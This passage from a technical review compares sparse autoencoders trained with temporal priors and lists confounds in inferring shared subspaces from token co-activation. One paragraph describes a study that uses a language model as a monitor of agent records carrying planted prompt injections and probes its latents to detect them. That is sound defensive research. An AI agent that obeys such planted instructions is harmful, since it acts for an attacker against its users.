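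The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original latent showed a smaller difference, and the random latents showed none. The partners may respond more to the subject because of how Luo and colleagues selected them. Many latents that fire in a segment would fire in almost any text, whereas high-ratio partners tend to be rare and specific.

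The partners therefore form topic groups. Their shared activity lasts as long as the subject does, but the test doesn't measure whether their values jointly encode anything. Two latents for separate medical terms would pass, and so might two latents that cover parts of one circular feature.

Their last experiment comes closer to a test of grouping. Luo and colleagues returned to the standard BatchTopK SAE and extended the reconstruction correction, so that a latent's past activity could also contribute along the directions of eight other latents. They compared four ways of choosing those eight, all with the same number of learned weights:

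- latents chosen at random
- the latent's co-activation partners
- random latents that do not fire near it, but whose decoder directions overlap with its own as much as the partners' directions do
- the latents whose decoder directions are closest to its own

The third choice, latents matched for overlap, serves as a control because partners tend to have overlapping directions, which could help reconstruction whether or not the latents fire together. The partners improved reconstruction only slightly more than the matched latents, so co-activation adds little beyond the overlap. The nearest directions gave the largest improvement, contrary to what Luo and colleagues expected. They conclude that the useful past information lies mainly along each latent's own direction, and that adding its nearest neighbours mostly refines the reconstruction there.

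The result favours geometry over co-activation for predicting which latents can stand in for one another over time. Engels and colleagues also used geometry when they clustered decoder directions by angle. However, a latent's nearest neighbours may be near-duplicates of it or may cover other parts of the same curved feature, and either could explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction error is also a weak criterion for grouping. If the SAE already encodes both coordinates of a feature accurately at the current token, past activity cannot improve the reconstruction, even if the coordinates belong together.

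### Larger models

Most of these measurements come from small models. Luo and colleagues measured *R* and the co-activation groups only in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The whole-vector measurements extend to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The largest model in this work, Pythia-12B, has been measured only indirectly. Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs on ten models and examined the coefficient that sets how much of its memory each latent keeps from one token to the next. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and across all ten models it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of parameters. They suggest that larger models may devote more latents to long-range context, but they did not test this.

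Other explanations are possible. Every SAE had 16,384 latents, or about 21 per residual stream dimension in Pythia-160M but only about three in Pythia-12B, so the larger model's latents may be broader. Luo and colleagues also examined only one layer of each model, and Cagnetta and Acevedo found that persistence depends on depth.

The learned memories are also short, even in the largest model, Pythia-12B. A latent at the 95th percentile there keeps 62% of its memory per token, which leaves 9% after five tokens. But Luo and colleagues found that the signal along latent directions stayed above its usual level for hundreds of tokens in the two smaller models where they measured it. The coefficient measures how much past activity helps the SAE reconstruct the current activation, so it can be low even for a subject that lasts for pages, as long as the latents for that subject keep firing.

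## Sparse autoencoders trained with temporal priors

Latents in an ordinary SAE can stay active on one subject for hundreds of tokens, even though training ignores token order. Several teams have built token order into training, mostly to get latents for subjects and styles instead of single words. A method can separate slow latents from fast ones without being designed to find which latents share a subspace, which is harder.

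### The prior in a standard SAE

Lubana and colleagues made the independence assumption of standard SAEs precise by treating the training loss as a statement about probabilities. For a text of *T* tokens, with activations *x*(*t*), latents *z*(*t*) and a dictionary *D*, the loss is

sum over *t* of ‖*x*(*t*) − *Dz*(*t*)‖² + λ*R*(*z*(*t*))

where *R* is a sparsity penalty. If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian, the first term is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of the probability of the activations given the latents. By Bayes' rule, the second term is then the negative logarithm of the prior, the probability of the latents before any data. The penalties add up across tokens, so the probabilities multiply:

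*P*(*z*(1), …, *z*(*T*)) ∝ exp(−λ*R*(*z*(1))) × … × exp(−λ*R*(*z*(*T*)))

This product is their Proposition 4.1. If *R* sums the activities of all latents, a latent active at strength 1 on ten consecutive tokens has the same prior probability as one active at strength 1 on ten tokens scattered over a document. But the bubbles model of video gives the consecutive run a higher probability.

The number of active latents must therefore follow the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues contrast this with their finding that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text.

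The corollary applies less strongly to BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch, for example an average of 20 per token. A late token with more content can use more than 20 latents, leaving fewer for simpler tokens. But the training does not favour a latent for having been active one token earlier.

Bhalla and colleagues add a loss that does this, and call the result a Temporal SAE (T-SAE). Lubana and colleagues predict part of each activation from its context. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) is the clearer name for their method, because the published version also uses the name "Temporal SAE". Luo and colleagues give each latent a memory. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations before training (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*).

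| Design | Language models in the main tests | How token order enters | What the design separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens | Two preset groups of latents |
| TFA | Gemma 2 2B | Attention over earlier activations | Two parts of each activation |
| Persistent SAE | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Running average for each latent | Latents along a continuous scale |
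| Turn-averaged SAE | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Average over a conversational turn | Turn-level content from token-level detail |

### T-SAE: a contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues start by modeling how a speaker produces text. Each token depends on the earlier text, on high-level variables such as subject and intent, and on low-level variables such as grammatical gender. They assume that the high-level variables stay nearly constant within a text and that an activation can be approximately reconstructed from them alone.

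The T-SAE reserves the first 20% of its roughly 16,000 latents for high-level variables. Its loss has three parts:

‖*x* − reconstruction from the high-level latents‖² + ‖*x* − reconstruction from all latents‖² + α × contrastive term

The first two parts come from the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small set of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself. For the third part, Bhalla and colleagues collect *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. Let *z*ᵢ be the high-level latents at the later token of pair *i*, and *z*ᵢ′ those at the earlier token. The contrastive term averages

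−log( exp(*s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ′)) / sum over *j* of exp(*s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ′)) )

over all pairs, where *s* is cosine similarity, and adds a mirror-image term that starts from the earlier token. If eight high-level latents are equally active at each of two neighbouring tokens, and six of them are the same, the similarity is 0.75. The low-level latents have no temporal term and learn whatever the others leave out.

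The comparison only weakly separates true neighbours from other tokens, because *s* lies between 0 and 1 (latents are never negative) and the formula has no constant to sharpen the differences. With 1,024 pairs, even perfect high-level latents would give the true neighbour a probability of 0.27%, against 0.10% by chance. In effect, the term rewards the similarity between neighbours minus the average similarity between unrelated tokens. The subtraction prevents collapse, as negative samples do in video networks.

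The T-SAE does about as well on the usual measures as SAEs without the temporal term. It explains 94% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations and 75% in Gemma 2 2B's, within a percentage point of the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs.

Bhalla and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict three labels from the latents: the category of an MMLU question (semantics), the particular question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Probes on T-SAE latents predicted semantics and context clearly better than probes on the other SAEs, with little or no loss for syntax. The high-level latents specialised in semantics and context, while syntax could be recovered from the low-level latents alone. In the Matryoshka SAE, almost all the information was in the first group of latents. The training partly accounts for the context result, because it rewards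 representations that are more similar for tokens from the same text than for tokens from different texts.

Bhalla and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B by pushing its activations along one latent's direction while it generated text. For 30 latents, another language model judged whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. High-level latents gave the best trade-off between the two, outperforming the best publicly available SAE for the same model. Strong steering with ordinary latents often produced the same token repeatedly. High-level latents probably do better because steering keeps a latent raised on every token, and they are trained to persist across tokens, while ordinary latents usually fire on a single word.

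The table compares several variants of the T-SAE with the normal T-SAE on Pythia-160M. It gives each variant's difference in variance explained, smoothness of the high-level latents (lower is smoother), and accuracy of probes that use five latents.

| Change | Variance explained | Smoothness score | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner drawn from up to about 25 tokens back | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
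| 50% high-level latents | −0.01 | 0.0 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level latents | 0.0 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Plain penalty on squared change | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row replaces the contrastive term with ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ′‖², the direct equivalent of the slowness penalties in video networks. It scores worse on semantics and context, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that it imposes less structure on the high-level latents. But those latents were also less smooth than those of a Matryoshka SAE without any temporal term (about 0.16 versus 0.12, where higher is less smooth). The penalty should have made them smoother, so it was probably too weak to matter, and the comparison is little evidence of how a properly tuned squared penalty would do.

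In the first row, increasing the lag between paired tokens greatly improved the context probe and worsened the syntax probe, but hardly changed the semantic probe.

The T-SAE sorts latents into two classes by timescale, and the researchers choose the size of each class in advance. It does not divide the roughly 3,300 high-level latents any further, because the contrastive term compares the whole high-level vector. The term also penalizes a group whose content changes while its energy persists. When a text moves from Monday to Tuesday, one latent switches off and another switches on, which lowers the similarity between the two tokens. The pooled penalty of Zou and colleagues would allow that exchange if both directions were in the same group. The T-SAE can lower its loss by keeping a general "weekday" latent in the high-level class and moving the individual days to the low-level class, so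 it might split a single circular feature between the two classes.

### What the smoothness score measures

Bhalla and colleagues introduced the smoothness score to compare latents directly. For each latent that is active at least once in a text, they find

the maximum over *t* of |*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − 1)| / ‖*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)‖

where *f* is the latent's activity and *x* the model's activation. They average this over the active latents and then over texts. The division avoids penalising a latent for changing when the activation itself changes sharply.

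The score is a poor measure of persistence because it depends only on each latent's largest jump. Suppose one latent switches on at strength 2 and stays on for 100 tokens, while another fires at strength 2 on a single token. If the model's activation changes by the same amount at both jumps, the two latents get the same score. The persistent latent would get a better score only if it rose gradually or was already on when the text began.

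The score also depends on scale, because it lacks the unit-variance constraint of slow feature analysis. Halving a latent's activity halves its score, so weak latents look smooth. A difference in score between two classes of latents may therefore reflect how strongly they fire as much as how long they stay active.

### TFA: predictable and novel parts

TFA changes the assumption about what is independent over time. Lubana and colleagues write each activation as the sum of two parts that share one dictionary,

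*x*(*t*) = *Dz*ₚ(*t*) + *Dz*ₙ(*t*) + error

An attention layer computes the predictable code *z*ₚ from earlier activations. The novel code *z*ₙ is an ordinary sparse encoding of what remains after subtracting *Dz*ₚ. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on *z*ₙ alone. Only the novel code has an independent prior, so the total code may be correlated from one token to the next.

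The attention layer also receives the current activation, which it uses to weight the earlier ones. "Predictable" therefore means that a mixture of earlier activations can approximate this part of the current one, not that the model could have forecast it before processing the token.

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three kinds of standard SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, then measured what each part of TFA contributes.

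| | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable part, share of norm | 76.2% | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| Predictable part alone, variance explained | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Novel part alone, variance explained | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Both parts, variance explained | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| BatchTopK SAE, variance explained | 72% | 79% | 75% |

The predictable part accounts for up to 80% of the reconstruction's norm but explains at most 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues attribute this gap to the slow signal dominating the average reconstruction while the fast signal dominates the changes. A constant offset could also produce the gap. If every activation were a constant vector of length 2 plus a varying vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the constant would account for 80% of the squared length and none of the variance. Activations in language models often have a large common offset,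 so some of the predictable part may be that offset.

The split also depends on how the two codes were trained. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module only to predict, it explained more than twice as much variance as the predictable part does inside TFA. The novel code in TFA therefore explains much of the variance that could have been predicted from context.

Even so, the predictable and novel codes behave very differently over time. Lubana and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the activations over token positions and split the frequencies into slow and fast halves with equal energy. They compared each code with each half using centred kernel alignment, which is near 1 when two representations agree about which tokens are similar. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs scored 0.35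 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they match the fast half better but still capture some of the slow half.

Another test used 50 stories written by GPT-5 with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Novel codes and standard SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. Adding noise to the activations merged the predictable code's blocks of similar tokens into larger ones, which the researchers take as a sign of structure at several scales.

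They also tested sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. In 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous variants ("The sailors man the boat"), they compared the code for the verb with the codes for the subject and the object. The similarities barely differed between the two versions for the predictable code, but differed a lot for the novel code and the standard SAEs.

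Some of this comes from the architecture. A code built from a mixture of earlier activations will usually be similar at neighbouring tokens, because the two mixtures draw on almost the same activations. A running average of the activations would be a useful baseline for the event test, since it would also change slowly within an event.

TFA does not sort latents by timescale. Both codes use the same dictionary, so a given direction can contribute to the slow part at one token and to the fast part at the next. Lubana and colleagues compare tokens rather than latents, so their results do not group directions. The trained attention layer might still contain relevant information. In Luo and colleagues' version, it has about 1.07 billion parameters, as many as four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. Matrices of that size can link any earlier latent to any later one, much like the table *M* in Hurri and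 Hyvärinen's magnitude model. Finding groups in them would require separating links within a feature from links between features that share a subject.

### Persistent SAEs: a memory for each latent

Luo and colleagues avoid dividing the latents or the activation in advance. The encoder first produces sparse activities *a*ⱼ(*t*) as in a BatchTopK SAE. Each latent then updates a state,

*h*ⱼ(*t*) = λⱼ*h*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)*a*ⱼ(*t*)

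and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. The coefficient λⱼ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it together with the other weights. The loss contains no term for smoothness. A latent acquires a large λ only if carrying its past activity forward improves the reconstruction.

This is the same running average as Földiák's trace, with δ = 1 − λ. Földiák used the trace only to update a neuron's connections, whereas here the average is the latent's output. The sparsity limit applies to the activities but not the states, so in Pythia-160M about 475 states per token are nonzero, compared with 22 activities. Most of these states are small remnants. Restricting the decoder to the 20 largest states reduces explained variance by about one percentage point in Pythia-160M and four in Gemma 2 2B. With all states, the Persistent SAE closely matches the standard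 SAEs.

The learned memories are mostly very short. The time in which a state falls to half its value, without new activity, is ln(½)/ln(λ) tokens:

| Latent | λ | Half-life in tokens | Share left after 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, median | 0.13 | 0.34 | Less than 0.001% |
| Pythia-160M, 95th percentile | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.03% |
| Pythia-160M, a latent for ethnic diversity and discrimination | 0.70 | 2.0 | 3% |
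| Pythia-12B, median | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.002% |
| Pythia-12B, 95th percentile | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, a latent for cosmology | 0.92 | 8.1 | 43% |

Although the coefficients grow with model size, 95% of latents have a half-life below a token and a half even in Pythia-12B.

The distribution seems stable. Luo and colleagues obtained medians between 0.134 and 0.142 from five starting points. Lengthening the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151.

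The slow latents are the 1% with the largest coefficients (164 latents), and the fast latents are the half with the smallest. The fast latents were easier to explain from their strongest examples, with an automated score of 0.93 against 0.84 for the slow latents in Pythia-160M. The fast latents fire relatively often on nouns, and the slower latents on punctuation and conjunctions.

To test what the slow states contain, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at each token. They added latents to the probe in various orders. The next table gives the probe's area under the ROC curve for Gemma 2 2B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

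| Representation | Order of adding latents | Variance explained | Probe with 0.5% of latents | Probe with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | Random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK SAE, running average with λ = 0.9 | Random | 25% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK SAE, running averages with learned λ | Slowest first | 73% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 73% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
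| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 73% | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The slowest 82 latents of the Persistent SAE carry nearly as much information about the subject as all 16,384. Using subject labels to choose the latents was only slightly better. Learning coefficients for an already trained SAE doesn't concentrate the information this way (third row). However, the best probe overall used a standard SAE with a fixed, fairly long running average. Averaging over tokens is enough to bring out the subject, but it makes reconstruction much worse. The Persistent SAE gathers the information in a few latents without this drop in reconstruction quality.

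The slow states are also very smooth, with a score of 0.05 in Pythia-160M (lower is smoother). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly built in, since the update shrinks every change by a factor of 1 − λ. The activities that feed those states are less smooth than those of ordinary SAEs (0.21 in Pythia-160M and 0.26 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.13 to 0.15). So a latent in this design can fire irregularly and still have a slow state, because the averaging fills the gaps.

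A test by Luo and colleagues supports this reading. They replayed an AI agent's records through Gemma 2 2B, which acted as a monitor. Some records contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page or email. The researchers trained a probe at the end of the planted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. The signal from fast latents started strong but fell towards chance, while the signal from slow states remained clearer at longer distances. Pushing the monitor's activations along directions built from slow latents also changed its yes-or-no verdict most consistently. With λ = 0.92, less than one part in a trillion of a state would remain after 350 tokens, so unless a few coefficients are much closer to 1, the signal must last because the same latents fire repeatedly. Luo and colleagues consider this one of two likely causes.

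Persistent SAEs replace the T-SAE's two classes with a continuous scale, but they also sort latents only by timescale. Each latent's state depends on its own past and not on any other latent's. Similar coefficients are no evidence of a shared subspace, since 95% of the latents in Pythia-160M have coefficients below 0.44, an average of about 350 per interval of 0.01. Luo and colleagues trained versions in which sets of latents shared one coefficient, but they formed the sets by index number, so the experiment tests how many coefficients are needed, not which latents belong together. Sets based on the angles between decoder directions would come closer to testing whether latents form groups.

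The coefficient λ may also understate how long a multidimensional feature persists. If a Monday latent had a long memory, its state would still be high when the text reached Tuesday, and the reconstruction would lie between the two days. Training would avoid that error by making the latent's λ small, even if the model represented some weekday throughout the passage.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson doubt that neighbouring tokens are the right pairs to compare, because they say latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a text and do not vary smoothly. They offer this as motivation and do not measure it, but the irregular activities behind Luo and colleagues' slow states are consistent with it. If so, a loss that rewards similarity between adjacent tokens would either miss such latents or change what they respond to.

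Der and colleagues instead train an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn, meaning one message in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the architecture and loss stay the same. Averaging largely cancels detail that varies from token to token and keeps what the tokens have in common. They describe it as a low-pass filter. It also discards the order of the activations within the turn.

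The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and a public collection of a million conversations. The autoencoders had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per turn. The experiments covered the plain design and a nested one, in which the first half of the latents must reconstruct the average and all the latents together must reconstruct each token. The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the activations' squared length.

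| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

Neither specialised SAE transfers well to the other kind of input. The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single tokens worse than an all-zero output, which would score 1. The nested design performs nearly as well as both specialised SAEs.

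To judge the latents, Der and colleagues had a language model describe each one and summarise each turn in 24 fields, such as content, form and voice. Another model then chose which list of latents covered the summary better, and it picked the turn-averaged latents in 87.9% of comparisons. Per-token latents, ranked by their highest activity in the turn, were better for picking the right text out of ten (95.0% against 73.9%), since their descriptions often name specific words.

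In one example, an assistant claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Among the per-token latents, the researchers found only ones about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to this kind of number puzzle. The researchers picked the examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

The method also gives smaller attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer influence later ones. For ten turns totaling 250 tokens, the graph has about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, instead of about 128,000. However, when Der and colleagues intervened on the model to check the graphs, the predicted and observed effects matched less well for turn-averaged latents than for per-token ones.

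Averaging has a serious drawback for finding subspaces because signed activations can cancel. If a turn covers all seven days of the week equally, and the days lie evenly on a circle, their positions average to zero and the plane of the circle disappears from the SAE's input. If the turn covered only Monday to Thursday, the average would keep about 56% of the length. The pooled energy in the video models would keep the feature's intensity in both cases, because it squares the components before averaging them. Turn averages therefore suit features whose content stays the same throughout a turn, such as topic or tone.

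Like the T-SAE, the nested SAE separates its latents into two classes, but it uses turns instead of neighbouring tokens. It also leaves the latents within each class ungrouped.

### Conflicting results from retraining

Luo and colleagues retrained both T-SAE and TFA for comparison, and some of their results contradict the original ones. The clearest conflict concerns the smoothness of the T-SAE's two classes, where a lower score means smoother latents:

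| Model | Trained by | High-level latents | Low-level latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two teams' results agree exactly on Gemma 2 2B but differ on Pythia-160M, where the high-level latents are the smoother class in the original work and the less smooth class in the retraining. Luo and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.01 for their scores, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal.

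The two set-ups are very similar, with the same layer, dictionary size, number of active latents and 20% split. Luo and colleagues used a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated text. They also weighted the two reconstruction losses 0.2 and 0.8, while the formula that Bhalla and colleagues give weights them equally. But a smaller weight on the high-level reconstruction should give the contrastive term more influence and make those latents smoother. The score's dependence on scale could also explain the different results. High-level latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which may make some of them fire strongly, and strong latents score badly however long they stay on. Comparing the two versions on a measure that fixes each latent's variance would test this.

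TFA also did worse when retrained. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE, whereas Lubana and colleagues found the two equal. The retrained TFA's novel latents were also harder to explain, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.89 for the best Persistent SAE latents.

This gap probably comes more from the training than from the design. A TFA whose predictable code is zero at every token is a sparse autoencoder with a shared encoder and decoder, so a well-trained TFA should not fall far behind one. Luo and colleagues used half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues and a learning rate about a third as high. The difference in size is more certain, since the retrained TFA has 15 to 43 times as many parameters as a standard SAE. In both conflicts, each team reports better results for its own method, and none of these works includes a comparison by an independent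 group.

Luo and colleagues also measured persistence with *R*, which does not depend on the smoothness score. *R* rose steadily with the learned coefficients of the Persistent SAE but did not clearly separate the two classes of the retrained T-SAE. A latent's membership in the high-level class therefore may not reliably indicate even how long its signal lasts.

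## Confounds in reading token co-variation as a shared subspace

Even a reliable measure of which latents persist and which fire near each other would not show that they share a subspace. Many other processes produce the same correlations, and some hide real groups. The table lists these confounds from easiest to hardest to remove.

| Confound | Effect on the measured correlation | What remains after the best control |
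|---|---|---|
| Very large activations, mostly at the first token | Far too high | Almost nothing |
| Changes in vector length | Slightly too high for every pair | Almost nothing |
| Position in the text | Too high or too low | Drift that differs from text to text |
| Repeated words and split words | Too high at short lags | Features that the text expresses by naming them |
| Rare latents | Unstable, often far too high | Latents too rare to test |
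| Fixed budget of active latents | Too low within a token | Little, if measured before the selection |
| Separate latents for the values of one feature | Too low within a token | Unrelated words that exclude each other in the same way |
| Splitting and absorption | Too high for some pairs, too low for others | Dependence on the dictionary |
| Content that attention carries forward | Too high, sometimes between different features | Most of it |
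| Shared topic | Too high for as long as the topic lasts | Narrow topics |

Several of the controls below are untried, meaning that no published study of co-variation across tokens appears to have used them.

### Very large activations

At a few tokens, a handful of residual stream coordinates reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. These massive activations always occur in the same coordinates, which *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists as 447, 378 and 138 for GPT-2. Their values are nearly constant, and they appear mainly at the first token and at delimiters such as periods (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026)).

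In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of vocabulary entries produce massive activations when they come first (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026)). The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. The massive activations form in the second block and stay about the same size until the last feed-forward layer (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026)), so an analysis of any middle layer will include them.

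A spike can make unrelated directions look tightly linked. Suppose a typical coordinate has size 1, and one token in 500 has a coordinate of size 1,000. Two unrelated directions that each have a cosine of only 0.05 with that coordinate then have activities of about 50 at the spike and about 1 elsewhere, so the correlation between their energies is 0.998.

The control is to drop the first position, as Luo and colleagues did when training their SAEs, and to leave out the spiking coordinates at all other positions. Dropping all delimiters instead would discard evidence about slow features, because the slower latents in Persistent SAEs fire relatively often on punctuation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* tests what the spikes do in the network by fixing the three coordinates at zero or at their median and comparing the effect with that of fixing three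 random coordinates. A grouping analysis could use the same comparison, but this is untried.

The coordinates and layers have to be found separately for each model. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows that in models that mix full and linear attention, isolated spikes can appear just before the full-attention layers.

### Vector length and position

When the whole activation vector gets longer, the energy of every component rises, so these energies are correlated even if the components are otherwise independent. If they are also Gaussian, the correlation is 0.02 when the standard deviation of the squared factor that scales the vector is 20% of its mean, and 0.09 when it is 50%. These correlations are small, but with a million tokens the sampling error is about 0.001, so every pair of components would pass a significance test.

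Dividing each vector by its own length removes the effect. The dimension and autocorrelation measures of Lubana and colleagues already do this, because they use cosine similarity. Scaling all activations by one constant so that their average length is 1 does not remove it. Dividing by length also introduces a small negative correlation between the energies along orthogonal directions, because they must then sum to 1. Among *n* equally strong directions, this correlation is −1/(*n* − 1) for each pair, or about −0.01 for a hundred directions. Subtracting the average correlation of random pairs corrects for this.

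Position in the text can also make unrelated latents co-vary. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream of GPT-2 Small into subspaces and searches for inputs that produce similar activations in each. In one subspace, the closest matches are tokens at very similar positions in their texts. Lubana and colleagues find that the statistics of activations change along the context, which suggests that many latents also fire more or less often as position increases.

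Suppose two independent latents each fire on 4% of tokens in the first quarter of a text and on 1% afterwards. Pooled over all positions, they fire together 1.55 times as often as expected from their average rates. Latents with opposite trends would fire together less often than expected.

We can correct for this by calculating the expected count separately at each position, for example by pairing one latent's activity in one text with the other's activity at the same position in another text. Neuroscientists use a similar correction when two neurons respond to the same stimulus. Correcting by position would bring the ratio in the example back to 1, but the method is untried for latents. It cannot remove drift whose speed varies between texts, as when one paper's abstract ends after 150 tokens and another's after 300. Position may also be a multidimensional feature itself, in which case the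 correction would remove a real group.

### Repeated words and split words

Many latents respond mostly to particular words. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that about a quarter of the latents it examined lie mostly in a subspace of their own, and that each of these responds to fewer than 100 vocabulary entries. When a passage repeats a word, the latents that respond to it fire again, so they appear to persist together.

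Lubana and colleagues found the same dependence on words when they clustered the SAE codes of a children's story. Standard SAE codes grouped tokens by word, such as the seven uses of "and", rather than by the event they described. Another GPT-2 subspace represents repetition itself. It usually groups activations by the current word, but it groups different words together when they are fairly rare and have occurred before.

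Words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens create correlations at lags of one or two, because their pieces always appear in the same order. Co-activation within a single token can also be ambiguous. *PolySAE* (2026) points out that an ordinary SAE may represent "Starbucks" with one latent for stars and another for coffee, which does not distinguish a composed name from two concepts that happen to occur together. PolySAE therefore adds explicit interaction terms to the decoder.

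Several untried controls could reduce these effects. We could measure lags in whole words, ignore coincidences that involve the same word twice, or subtract each latent's average activity for the current token. Subtraction is the most thorough, but it can remove the feature of interest. A Monday latent fires mainly on the word "Monday", so subtraction would leave little of its activity.

### Rare latents

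Ratios of observed to expected coincidences are unreliable when the expected number is close to zero. If two unrelated latents each fire ten times in a million tokens, the expected number of coincidences within 16 tokens is 0.0033, so a single coincidence gives a ratio of about 300. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If all the latents were this rare and independent, about 440,000 pairs would reach that ratio by chance.

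Luo and colleagues guard against small samples when they measure persistence by requiring at least 256 firings per latent and at least 64 usable firings at every lag. They search for co-activating partners in one set of documents and test them on another, where accidental pairs would rarely recur. Another option is to add 1 to both the observed and the expected counts, which lowers the ratio from 300 to 2.

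None of these controls tests the rarest latents. Some values of a feature are much rarer than others, so a search for groups of latents could find the plane of a circular feature but miss part of the circle.

### Errors that the dictionary adds

The remaining errors in latent counts come from the SAE. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number of active latents per token, so stronger latents can keep a latent inactive even when its feature is present. Suppose the limit is 20, strong latents take 18 of those places, and four weaker latents are equally likely to take the last two. Each weak latent is then active half the time, and any two have a correlation of −1/3, even if their features are independent.

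This error can look like a circular feature, whose constant total energy also lowers the correlation within a token but not between tokens. We can avoid this by measuring the activity before the selection step, or by projecting the residual stream onto the decoder directions. Luo and colleagues used projections to measure persistence, but this control is untried for testing groups. Projections also introduce an error, because directions 60° apart have an energy correlation of 0.25 if the activations vary equally in all directions. We must therefore compare pairs with equal overlap.

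The number of latents active per input also changes how an SAE divides a multidimensional feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres. With about four active latents per input, a small fixed set of latents covered each shape and fired together. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents overlapped on each shape. The same data can therefore produce different correlations between latents depending on how many are active. SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B resembled the overlapping case on average for all five designs tested.

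If an SAE instead gives each weekday its own latent, the latents form a real group but look unrelated or even anti-correlated within a token. The anti-correlation is hard to detect. If weekday names make up 0.1% of tokens and each of seven latents fires on one day, the correlation between any two is only −0.00014. Independent latents with the same rates would fire together on about two tokens in 100 million, so never seeing two fire together is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Restricting the analysis to weekday tokens gives a correlation of −0.17, but this requires knowing the feature in advance.

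Bhalla, Fel and colleagues address the problem with an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each latent *i* has a state *s*ᵢ of 1 if active and −1 if not, and the probability of a combination of states is proportional to

exp( sum over pairs of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + sum over *i* of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

The field *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent fires. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the association between two latents with the states of all the others held fixed. Latents that cover a shape together should have positive couplings, and latents that divide it among themselves should have strongly negative ones, so the method treats strong couplings of either sign as evidence of a group.

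To compare this with other measures, they took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires given that the other does) separated the three sets more clearly than the correlation of activation strengths or the similarity of decoder directions did. But this test used only nine latents, chosen with labels.

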